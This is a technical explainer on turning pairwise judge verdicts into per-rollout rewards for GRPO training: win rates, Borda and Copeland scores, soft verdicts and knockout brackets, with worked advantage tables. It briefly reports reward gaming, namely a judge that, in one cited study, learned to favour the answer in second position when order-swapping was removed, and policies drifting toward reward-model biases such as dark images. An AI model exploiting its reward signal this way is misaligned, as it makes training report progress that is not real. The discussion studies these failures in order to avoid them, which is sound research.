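# Round-robin, knockout and Borda-style rewards from pairwise judges in group-relative reinforcement learning

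## Why turn pairwise verdicts into a reward for each sampled answer?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language or image model after its initial training. The model answers a prompt, a reward function scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can compute the score by checking the result. No such check exists for a travel plan, a research report or a picture, so developers usually have a second model, the judge, grade the answers. Some training methods have the judge compare answers two at a time instead of grading them one by one, then convert its verdicts into a reward for each answer.

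The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one sample from the policy, such as a text, an image or the whole trajectory of an agent that calls tools. A group is the set of G rollouts sampled for the same prompt in one training step.

### From rewards to advantages

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. The algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the mean reward of the group as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an advantage, the signed weight with which the update makes it more or less likely:

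A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token of a rollout carries the same advantage. The full objective also clips large steps and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither enters A_i. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) use G as the divisor in the standard deviation and set the advantages to zero when all rewards in the group are equal, so that group's rewards contribute nothing to the policy update. They also note that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the advantages.

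A made-up group of four rollouts illustrates this with three sets of scores. The second set has a tenth of the spread of the first. The third is the same as the second, except that the judge has scored rollout C 0.05 too high.

| Rollout | Spread-out scores | Advantage | Bunched scores | Advantage | Bunched, with error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.34 | 0.86 | +1.34 | 0.86 | +0.65 |
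| B | 0.70 | +0.45 | 0.84 | +0.45 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.82 | −0.45 | 0.87 | +1.03 |
| D | 0.30 | −1.34 | 0.80 | −1.34 | 0.80 | −1.59 |

The first two groups produce identical updates, although the spread of their scores differs tenfold. The error of 0.05 changes C from a rollout the update discourages to the one it encourages most. In the spread-out group, the same error would only have moved C from −0.45 to −0.29, and no sign would have changed.

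Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group mean (it also drops a division by answer length). Rollout A would then get +0.30 in the spread-out group and +0.03 in the bunched one. The change was motivated by tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, where dividing gives extra weight to prompts that nearly all rollouts solve or nearly all fail, because their rewards have a small standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives that weight for large groups as 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts. It is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 7 at p = 0.02. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing the division also reduces the weight of questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones,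 which may be worth learning from.

### Judging one answer or two

A pointwise judge reads one rollout without seeing the others and returns a number, for instance from 0 to 100. A pairwise judge reads two rollouts for the same prompt and returns the better one, or a tie. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the reward models that supply pointwise scores are typically trained on comparisons between outputs too. Those comparisons were made earlier and between other answers, whereas a pairwise judge compares the rollouts that the update will reinforce or suppress.

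The main practical defect of pairwise judges is position bias, meaning that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. For GPT-4.1-mini the count was 17, which chance could explain. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference verdicts, and found that swapping the order changed the preferred answer in 32 to 50 per cent of pairs. On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping it changed 19 to 47, so randomness in the judge's sampling was not the cause. Where swapping changed the verdict, the original verdict had matched the reference 47 to 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

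*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges are less consistent when the answers resemble each other. This is the more worrying result for training, because a single model writes all the answers in a group of rollouts. The study gave thirteen judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of clearly different ability; in the hard set, one model wrote all six. A pair counted as inconsistent if the verdict changed with the order, even if only between a win and a tie. The share of inconsistent pairs was higher in the hard set for all thirteen judges, rising from 7 to 25 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 14 to 44 per cent for GPT-5-Chat. It rose from 15 to 33 per cent for human annotators, though different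 people saw the two orders. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a current frontier model may well do better.

Position bias can pass directly into the reward. Suppose a program always shows the rollout with the lower index first, and the judge, unable to tell the rollouts apart, always picks the one shown first. Rollout 1 then wins all its comparisons and the last rollout loses all of them. With four rollouts and the share of wins as the reward, the numbering alone produces advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as those of the spread-out group in the table.

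The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict that survives the swap and recording a tie otherwise. In the example, every pair would become a tie, so all rewards would be equal and the group would yield no update. That is the right outcome when the judge's verdicts carry no information about the answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, has a judge score both members of a pair and adds up the scores from the two orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also compares each pair twice.

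This doubles the number of judge calls. Shaik and colleagues could partly predict a flip from the judge's internal activations during the first call. Such predictions might make some of the second calls unnecessary, but they did not measure any saving.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that critics have been too hard on pairwise judges, because inconsistency concentrates in pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake barely reduces the accuracy of the overall ranking. This is a fair point when the texts or systems being ranked differ widely. It applies less to GRPO, where all the answers in a group may be nearly equal in quality and dividing by the standard deviation scales even tiny differences up to the same spread as large ones.

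### When the scores bunch together

If pairwise judges are this unsteady on similar answers, the case for using them has to be that pointwise judges are worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that they are, and call the problem "discriminative collapse". As the policy improves, its rollouts for a prompt become more alike, and a pointwise judge scores them within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, but the noise in its scores does not shrink to match. They illustrate this with a single training query, scoring its rollouts once to measure the spread within the group, then scoring each rollout repeatedly to measure how much its score varied. The two quantities were of comparable size. Since the spread from a single round of scoring already includes the noise, this leaves little room for real differences in quality.

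Other work suggests that this bunching is common. *QUEST* (2026), which built a reward for research agents, found that about half of its pointwise rubric scores were near the maximum. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on forming hypotheses, 95 to 98 per cent of the assessments in scientific domains were 4 or higher on a five-point scale. Finer scales may not help much, because judges leave most of the scale unused. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and got only about twenty distinct values.

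Noise in the scores can give a rollout's advantage the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each observed score as a true reward plus an error, so a rollout's gap from the group mean contains its own error minus the group's average error. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, that difference has variance s²(1 − 1/G) in a group of G rollouts. In a group of eight, a rollout whose true reward is one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign about 14 per cent of the time if s equals the standard deviation of the true rewards, and about 30 per cent of the time if s is twice that. Wrong signs are more common for rollouts closer to the mean.

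Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, reached a similar diagnosis in text-to-image training, where they call the problem an "illusory advantage". During long runs the scores of their pointwise reward models kept rising while the pictures deteriorated. One reward model pushed the policy towards over-saturated colours, another towards an unnaturally dark style. Their explanation starts from the advantage formula. Write Δr_i for a rollout's reward minus the group mean and σ for the group's standard deviation, so that A_i = Δr_i/σ. Leave out clipping and the penalty term, treat σ as a constant for the group, and it moves to the front of the gradient:

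gradient = (1/σ) × (the gradient with Δr_i in place of A_i)

They conclude from this that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ, and that a small σ turns trivial score gaps into large updates.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't follow that a group with bunched scores produces a larger update than a spread-out one. Δr_i and σ come from the same scores, so both shrink when the scores bunch together. Unless all rewards are equal, the mean square of the advantages in a group is always exactly 1. Vojnovic and Yun describe this invariance, which is why the first two groups in the table had identical advantages. A bunched group therefore produces an update of ordinary size from differences that may be mostly error. Wang and colleagues claim as one benefit of comparisons that win rates spread out more widely than scores, but dividing by σ removes that extra spread too. If comparisons help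 under GRPO, they help because they put the rollouts in a better order or space them more sensibly.

The harm this division does in practice also varies. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight rollouts, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.5 whenever the rewards differ, so dividing by it scales differences up only two to three times. With graded rewards, σ can be much smaller. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains recommenders on the share of responders who named an item, shows that an item named by one responder out of 40 can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One of its runs with these averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, and the per-group division even helped. The paper therefore treats the magnification as a worst case.

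Comparing two answers directly can reveal a difference that separate scores miss. In the largest direct test among these works, Landesberg had the same GPT-5 judge score the answers in 7,000 pairs individually and also compare them. Pointwise scores tied on 59.8 per cent of the pairs and pairwise verdicts on 3.9 per cent. Choosing by pairwise verdict captured 61 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice, against 21 per cent for choosing by score, though 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels marked one answer as better, the pairwise judge chose one in nearly all of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also found comparison more accurate than scoring for both judges it tried, but on near ties every format was close to chance.

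However, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring in the test closest to group training. Landesberg compared all six pairs among four candidates to select a winner. With GPT-4.1-mini, this captured 12 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 26 per cent when each candidate was scored separately. With GPT-5, the figures were 69 and 80 per cent. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples were small, at 100 and 40 prompts, and no policy was being trained. Still, doing better on isolated pairs evidently does not guarantee a better choice when several verdicts have to be combined.

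### Many verdicts, one number per rollout

That combining step is necessary because the GRPO formula needs a numerical reward r_i for each rollout, and "A beats B" doesn't assign a number to either one. A may have won because it is excellent or because B is poor. This isn't a problem with only two rollouts. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better one then gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap in reward. With three or more rollouts, the designer has to choose which pairs the judge sees and how to combine the results into one reward per rollout.

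The obvious method, described in *Open Rubric System* (2026), is to compare every rollout in a group with every other, which takes G(G−1)/2 comparisons for G rollouts. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, or 56 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, while a pointwise judge needs eight calls. With the 64 rollouts per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, judging both orders takes 4,032 calls for every prompt in every training step, compared with 64 for a pointwise judge.

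## How does a round-robin win count become a reward and an advantage?

When the judge compares every pair in the group, a design called a round-robin, each rollout collects G − 1 verdicts. The simplest reward is the share of those comparisons that it wins. Write o_ij for the outcome between rollouts i and j from i's side: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. The win rate of rollout i is

w_i = (1/(G − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} o_ij, where o_ij + o_ji = 1

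Every comparison is therefore worth one point, split between the two rollouts. The outcome o_ij can also be a fraction. If the judge compares the same pair several times, o_ij is the share of verdicts for i. If the judge returns a probability that i is better (a soft verdict), o_ij can be that probability. GRPO then treats w_i like any other reward.

The G(G − 1)/2 comparisons are worth one point each, so after division by G − 1 the win rates add up to G/2 and their mean is 1/2, whatever the judge decides. The average training reward therefore cannot show whether the policy is improving. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used this reward and tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. They describe the average reward as constantly zero, but their formula gives 1/2; the average becomes zero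 only after GRPO subtracts the mean.

The mean stays at 1/2 only if each comparison distributes a full point and every rollout takes part in equally many comparisons. Suppose A beats B and C, and the judge never compares B with C. The win rates are then 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3. Ties can also lower the mean, because some published formulas, including the one Liu and colleagues use, count only wins and would give neither rollout anything for a tie. This doesn't matter if the judge has to pick a winner.

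### From control tasks to GRPO

The reward predates its use in GRPO. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as part of Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which was tested on simulated control tasks such as steering a four-legged robot. A preference function compares two trajectories and returns 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the first is better. A trajectory's reward is its average preference over other trajectories from the same policy. Within a group this is 2w_i − 1, the win rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The paper proves that repeated updates on this reward approach a minimax winner, a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats more than half the time.

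In practice, SPO keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, instead of sampling a group. It compares each new trajectory with every one in the queue, then replaces the oldest with the new one. SPO also splits the reward equally over all the steps of the trajectory, so that the learning algorithm has a reward for every action. Swamy and colleagues prove that the split does not change which policies are best.

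The queue works because the robot faces the same task every time. A language model answers a different prompt each time, and comparing a poem with a travel plan makes little sense. Swamy and colleagues point out that language models therefore need several answers to each prompt. GRPO already samples several, so it can use win rates without generating extra answers.

They also compared SPO with a reward model that learned continuously from the same kind of comparisons, with some of the preferences reversed at random. SPO performed about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over all the comparisons it has learned from, whereas a raw win rate averages only over one trajectory's own opponents.

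In August 2025, Wang and colleagues used win rates in GRPO for text-to-image training. Their policy generates eight images for each prompt, a pairwise reward model called UnifiedReward-Think compares them, and each image's win rate replaces its score. The request counts in their timing test work out to 28 per group of eight, or one per pair, so the judge doesn't see each pair again in the reverse order to correct for position bias, even though their formula runs over ordered pairs.

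### Why every strict ranking gives the same advantages

Suppose the verdicts rank the group strictly, with no ties and no contradictions. The best rollout wins G − 1 comparisons, the next G − 2, and so on down to 0. The whole numbers from 0 to G − 1 have a variance of (G² − 1)/12. Turning counts into rates divides this by (G − 1)², so the win rates have

variance = (G + 1)/(12(G − 1))

For a group of four, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 1/2, their variance is 5/36 and their standard deviation is 0.373. Subtracting the mean from each win rate and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

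This calculation doesn't depend on how good the answers are or how far apart they are in quality. In any strictly ranked group, the best rollout gets an advantage of √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)), and each place down the ranking lowers the advantage by √(12/(G² − 1)). For a group of eight, these values are 1.53 and 0.44. As G grows, the top advantage approaches √3, about 1.73.

A second made-up group of four shows how this affects unequal gaps. Rollout A is far better than B, C and D, which are almost equally good. The table gives the advantages from pointwise scores, from a pairwise judge that always picks a winner, and from a pairwise judge that calls B, C and D equal.

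| Rollout | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from strict verdicts | Advantage with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.73 | +1.34 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.52 | −0.46 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.48 | −0.69 | −1.34 | −0.58 |

If the scores are right, strict verdicts make the update encourage B, a mediocre answer, and discourage D three times as strongly as C, even though D is only trivially worse. A judge that can declare ties avoids this and produces advantages close to those from the scores. Several of these methods force a choice on every pair, which discards useful information.

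But if the 0.90 is a mistake, equal spacing limits the harm. In a group of eight, a single outlier can reach an advantage of √(G − 1) = 2.65 with pointwise scores, but at most 1.53 with a strict ranking. The choice between them depends on whether the judge's large gaps can be trusted.

Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, does not recover how far apart the answers are in quality. With strict verdicts, the best rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 1/2 = +0.50 whether the answers are close or far apart. A strict ranking has the largest variance that any set of verdicts can produce, even when the answers hardly differ. Ties and cycles both reduce this variance, but cycles need separate treatment.

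Wang and colleagues separated the effect of even spacing from the effect of a better judge. They scored each image with UnifiedReward, a pointwise model, compared the scores pair by pair, and trained on the resulting win rates. This keeps the images in the same order and changes only the gaps between their rewards. On UniGenBench, their own benchmark of how faithfully images follow a prompt, using win rates instead of raw scores raised the result from 63.62 to 64.32. Switching to the pairwise judge raised it to 69.46. On GenEval, an existing benchmark, the three results were 67.28, 68.13 and 70.53.

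Even spacing thus accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 on GenEval. The rest came with the change of judge. But converting the scores to win rates also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images caused by training on the raw scores, and the authors conclude that the relative objective is the main source of stability. Their sample images support that for this reward model. A plausible reason is that win rates cap outliers, so an image that exploits the reward model's bias towards dark images can no longer get an exceptionally large advantage.

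Another test reversed each verdict with a probability of 10 per cent, which should be fairly harmless. A reversal turns an outcome o into 1 − o, so the expected outcome becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × o. On average, every win rate moves towards 1/2 by the same proportion, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes that. The reversals also add random scatter. In a group of eight, this scatter has a standard deviation of about 0.11, while neighbours in the ranking are 0.14 apart before the shrinkage. Neighbours will often change places, but the best and worst images will rarely swap with each other.

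The scores fell only slightly, from 69.46 to 67.92 on UniGenBench and from 70.53 to 70.12 on GenEval. Independent reversals are the easiest errors to tolerate, though, because they partly cancel over a rollout's seven comparisons, whereas a judge biased toward long answers or dark pictures makes the same mistake in all seven.

### Borda and Copeland scores

Voting theory has two standard ways of combining pairwise results, the Borda score and the Copeland score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn from a stated distribution. The win rate is the Borda score when the opponent is picked at random from the rest of the group. The Copeland score is the number of opponents that the answer beats by majority verdict, whatever the margin.

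When the judge gives one verdict per pair, that verdict is also the majority. The Copeland score is then G − 1 times the win rate, if a tie counts as one half in both, and the advantages are identical. With several verdicts per pair, the Copeland score and the win rate can rank responses differently. Suppose the judge gives five verdicts per pair. A beats each of the others by 3 to 2, B beats both C and D by 5 to 0, and C beats D by 3 to 2.

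| Rollout | Opponents beaten | Advantage from Copeland score | Verdicts won, out of 15 | Advantage from Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 9 | +0.47 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 12 | +1.41 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 5 | −0.78 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 4 | −1.09 |

A is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other more than half the time. The Copeland score puts A first, while the Borda score puts B well ahead. The Borda score seems the safer choice for training, because the Copeland score counts a 3–2 result as a full win. Such a result is weak evidence of any difference, since five coin tosses split 3–2 one way or the other in 62.5 per cent of cases. The Copeland score separates C from D by 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the Borda score.

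Margins help only if repeated verdicts add information. If a judge always gives the same verdict when a pair is repeated in the same order, as the judges Shaik and colleagues tested did, a 5–0 result carries no more information than a single verdict.

The Copeland winner and the Borda winner are easy to confuse. Swamy and colleagues describe the Copeland winner as the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up average preferences, which gives the Borda winner. The two coincide in their example because every preference there is either unanimous or exactly even.

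*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a single model, Qwen3-8B, write four answers to each prompt and then judge each of the six pairs four times. The reward pools all the verdicts, so an answer earns less for winning a pair 3–1 than for winning it 4–0. This makes the reward a Borda score, although the paper calls it "Copeland-style".

Each pair gets four verdicts, two in each order, to offset position bias. Swapping the order matters more here than with a fixed judge, because Ou and colleagues also train the judging. A verdict earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser by overall win rate, and −1 if it ranks below.

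This rule would have a loophole without swapping. If the program always showed the answers in numerical order, a judge that always chose the second one would rank them by number, and every verdict would agree with that ranking. When Ou and colleagues removed the swapping, the judge came to favour the second position. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, was 54.01 per cent without swapping, compared with 59.90 per cent with it and 52.37 per cent before training.

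The reward also includes a length rule to stop answers from growing longer. A win counts only if the winner's length is within 20 per cent of the loser's, and it is worth the loser's length divided by the winner's. A winner 10 per cent shorter than its opponent earns 1.11 points, and one 10 per cent longer earns 0.91. In summarisation training, average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations without this rule and stayed around 600 with it.

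As a side effect, the rule makes the reward favour answers of typical length as well as good ones. A pair that fails the length test gives no points to either answer, but the divisor stays the same. If the best of four answers is 30 per cent longer than the other three, which are equally long, it has no valid comparisons and gets a reward of zero. If the other three rank without ties, they win 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and the best and worst answers both receive an advantage of −0.90.

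### Soft verdicts and paired scores

A soft verdict records a narrow win without any repetition. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, use soft verdicts to train a model that writes captions for memes. Their reward model gives each meme a score s, and the probability that meme i is funnier than meme j is σ(s_i − s_j), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer one strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference. Adding up a meme's probabilities against all its opponents gives its expected Borda count:

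EBC_i = Σ_{j≠i} σ(s_i − s_j)

When the scores are far apart, every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the expected count is close to the ordinary number of wins. When the scores are close together, σ(x) is approximately 1/2 + x/4, so the expected count is approximately a linear function of s_i. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives nearly the same advantages as using the scores directly. In both cases, soft win rates rank the memes in the order of their scores, so this kind of comparison adds no information about the order.

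The quality of the ranking depends on the reward model. Li and colleagues compared rankings by expected Borda count with human rankings for five meme templates, each with 10 to 15 memes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With Keye-VL-8B as the base model, fine-tuning raised τ from between 0.05 and 0.29 to about 0.78. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the fine-tuned values ranged from 0.14 to 0.56.

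When some comparisons are missing, their algorithm divides each meme's total by the number of opponents it faced. It can also add a constant α to both the total and the number of opponents, to prevent overconfidence about memes with few comparisons. This correction can raise a score but never lower it. With α = 1, a meme that lost its only comparison moves from 0 to 1/2, but one that won stays at 1. Adding α/2 to the total and α to the number of opponents would pull both towards 1/2.

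*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that retains more information from each judgment than a win count does. For open-ended prompts, the judge scores two rollouts together, giving each a score from 0 to 10. It scores every pair in both orders, and a rollout's reward is the average of its scores. With eight rollouts, each reward averages 14 scores.

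With a real judge, this reward falls somewhere between an ordinary pointwise score and a win rate, so a 9–8 result can count for less than a 9–2 result. It would be a pointwise score if the judge ignored the other answer, and ten times the win rate if the judge always gave 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The two scores need not add up to a constant, so the mean reward varies from group to group, but GRPO subtracts it anyway.

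Averaging the scores adds noise that win rates do not have. A judge may score leniently in one call, awarding 9 and 8, and strictly in the next, awarding 6 and 5. The win rate depends only on which response scored higher in each call, whereas the averaged scores also depend on how lenient the judge was. Using the difference between the two scores in each call would remove this noise and still preserve the margin.

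### When the scale of the reward matters

Different papers put the same results on different scales. For a strict ranking of four rollouts with one verdict per pair, the rewards look like this:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Win rate | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average preference, as in Swamy and colleagues | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Share of all verdicts in the group, as in Ou and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

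Such shifts and rescalings don't change GRPO's advantages, so all four rows give the same ones. Min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest reward in the group and divides by the range, doesn't change them either. In Ou and colleagues' paper, the formula divides by the number of verdicts in the whole group, while the worked illustration divides by the number of opponents. For four answers the results differ by a factor of two, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

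The scale matters if the program adds another reward before normalising. Suppose A has a formatting error that lowers its reward by 0.5. With win counts, A drops from 3 to 2.5 and stays ahead of B's 2. With win rates, it drops from 1 to 0.5 and falls behind B's 0.67. Normalising each reward separately before adding them makes the result the same for counts and rates, and explicit weights then set how much each reward contributes.

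Wang and colleagues combined the win rate with a reward from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 71.26, but all four measures of image quality fell slightly. The win rate did not prevent the policy from shifting toward what CLIP rewards, although they saw no obvious reward hacking.

The scale of the reward also matters in methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, using win counts instead of win rates makes every advantage G − 1 times as large, or seven times as large in a group of eight. Changing the group size while using raw counts therefore also changes the size of the updates.

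The training objective of Li and colleagues depends on scale in yet another way. They call it GRPO, but it does not use a mean-subtracted advantage. It turns the expected Borda counts into positive weights that add up to 1, in proportion to exp(EBC_i/T), where T is a temperature the developer chooses. It raises the log-probability of each caption according to its weight, while a penalty limits drift from the starting model. Even the lowest-ranked caption is pushed up, though more weakly. If the captions are fresh samples from the policy, subtracting the mean weight would not change the average update, but it would usually make single updates less noisy.

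With T = 1, win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 produce weights of 0.38, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, while win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Li and colleagues define the expected Borda count as a sum, but their algorithm divides it by the number of opponents. A temperature that suits one version therefore makes the weights in the other much sharper or flatter.

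## How do knockout brackets and repeated tournaments cut the quadratic cost?

The number of comparisons in a round-robin grows roughly with the square of the group size. A group of 8 rollouts requires 28 comparisons, while a group of 16 requires 120, or 240 judge calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

How much this slows training depends on the share of each step spent judging. Liu and colleagues used eight rollouts per prompt and found that training took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. Their pointwise runs took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps on 64 GPUs, so a pairwise run of 1,200 steps would take about a month. They said they did not run larger pairwise experiments because of the longer training time.

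The slowdown can be much smaller for agents, probably because they spend so long searching and calling tools. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a travel-planning agent on eight groups of 16 rollouts per step. Comparing all pairs took 960 judge calls against 128 for pointwise scoring, 7.5 times as many, but training time rose only from 57 minutes to just over two hours. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) timed the judge alone. A pairwise judge took 560 seconds per step, and IRPM's own pointwise judge took 210.

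A round-robin also causes delay. Some systems train asynchronously, generating new rollouts before earlier ones have received their rewards. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) points out that the slowest rollout in a group enters its comparisons late. By the time the rewards are ready, the policy may differ from the version that generated the answers.

### Knockouts that only pick a winner

In a knockout, the program pairs the answers at random, and the winner of each match advances. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so finding a champion among G answers takes G − 1 comparisons, or seven for a group of eight.

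Developers first used knockout brackets with pairwise judges to select a single answer, not to train a policy. *PairJudge RM* (2025) uses one to pick the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does the same with 32 candidates per question, which takes 31 comparisons in five rounds instead of the 496 needed to compare every pair. Its larger judge picked a correct answer 77.4 per cent of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. Taking a majority of five verdicts per match raised this to 79.7 per cent.

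For reinforcement learning, the same paper uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, computed from a round-robin or from a sample of its pairs. In an online discussion, *Regarding the rewards in the knockout tournament*, the developers confirmed that their GRPO rewards did not depend on the round in which an answer was eliminated. Song and colleagues nevertheless describe the knockout as that paper's way of reducing the computation in reinforcement learning, and say it takes about n log n comparisons. It actually takes n − 1 comparisons, spread over log n rounds.

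The reported training compared each of eight rollouts with four sampled opponents, which makes 32 comparisons per prompt. A full round-robin needs only 28, so sampling saved no comparisons at this group size, unless the alternative was to judge every pair in both orders.

A knockout suits selection, where only the winner matters. But GRPO needs a reward for every rollout, and a knockout gives little information about the losers. In a group of eight, four rollouts lose their only match, and the results alone can't rank those four.

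### Seeded elimination, step by step

ArenaRL (Zhang et al.) turns a knockout into a full ranking by adding a preliminary round and using the judge's scores to break ties. The procedure has six steps.

1. The policy writes one rollout by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This rollout is the anchor. The policy samples the other G − 1 rollouts with more randomness.
2. The judge compares each sampled rollout with the anchor in both orders and scores both. A sampled rollout's seeding score is its own score from that comparison. The anchor's is its average over all its comparisons.
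3. The program sorts the rollouts by seeding score and pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. This should keep the best rollouts apart until the later rounds.
4. The rollout with the higher score in each match advances. If the scores are equal, the published algorithm advances the rollout listed second, which in the first round is the lower seed.
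5. The program ranks the rollouts by how far they got. It orders those that went out in the same round by their total score from the seeding and the bracket.
6. A rollout's reward is 1 − rank/(G − 1), where the best rollout has rank 0.

The seeding and the bracket take G − 1 comparisons each, for a total of 2(G − 1), which is 4/G of the round-robin's total. The method therefore needs as many comparisons as a round-robin for a group of four rollouts, half as many for eight and a quarter as many for 16.

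The final rewards are the same as the win rates of a strict ranking, so they give the same evenly spaced advantages.

### A bracket worked by hand

In a made-up example, eight rollouts are named A to H from best to worst, and the judge always prefers the better one but is harsher in some calls than in others. During seeding, a harsh call gives B 13 and the anchor, E, 11. A more lenient call gives F 14 and E 16. The program sorts by each rollout's own score, not its lead over the anchor, so it seeds F above B.

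In the first round, A beats H 18–10, B beats D 16–11, E beats F 16–14 and C beats G 17–12. In the semi-finals, A beats B and C beats E, both 17–15. A then beats C in the final.

| Rollout | Seeding score | Seed | Went out in | Total score | Final place | Advantage | Round-robin advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | Champion | – | 1 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| B | 13 | 6 | Semi-final | 44 | 4 | +0.22 | +1.09 |
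| C | 17 | 2 | Final | – | 2 | +1.09 | +0.65 |
| D | 16 | 3 | First round | 27 | 6 | −0.65 | +0.22 |
| E | 15 | 4 | Semi-final | 46 | 3 | +0.65 | −0.22 |
| F | 14 | 5 | First round | 28 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.65 |
| G | 12 | 7 | First round | 24 | 7 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| H | 10 | 8 | First round | 20 | 8 | −1.53 | −1.53 |

Every verdict was correct, but D and E get advantages with the wrong sign. The ranking also contradicts the judge's seeding verdicts that B and D beat E. The 14 comparisons covered 12 of the 28 pairs, because E met F and C twice each. These verdicts are enough to prove that A is first and E fifth, but the bracket loses this information because it keeps only the seeding scores, not which response won each comparison.

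I chose the numbers to be unlucky, but in any group of eight, the match results settle only first and second place. Total scores decide the order of the other six rollouts within their rounds. Those scores come from different opponents and different calls, so a harsh call can drop a rollout several places. Seeding by each rollout's lead over the anchor would remove some of this noise.

The sign of a rollout's advantage also depends only on its first match. The four winners take places one to four, which have positive advantages, and the four losers take places five to eight, which have negative ones. Training therefore always discourages a good rollout that meets a better one in the first round. Accurate seeding is important because it makes this less likely.

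### Double elimination and the Swiss system

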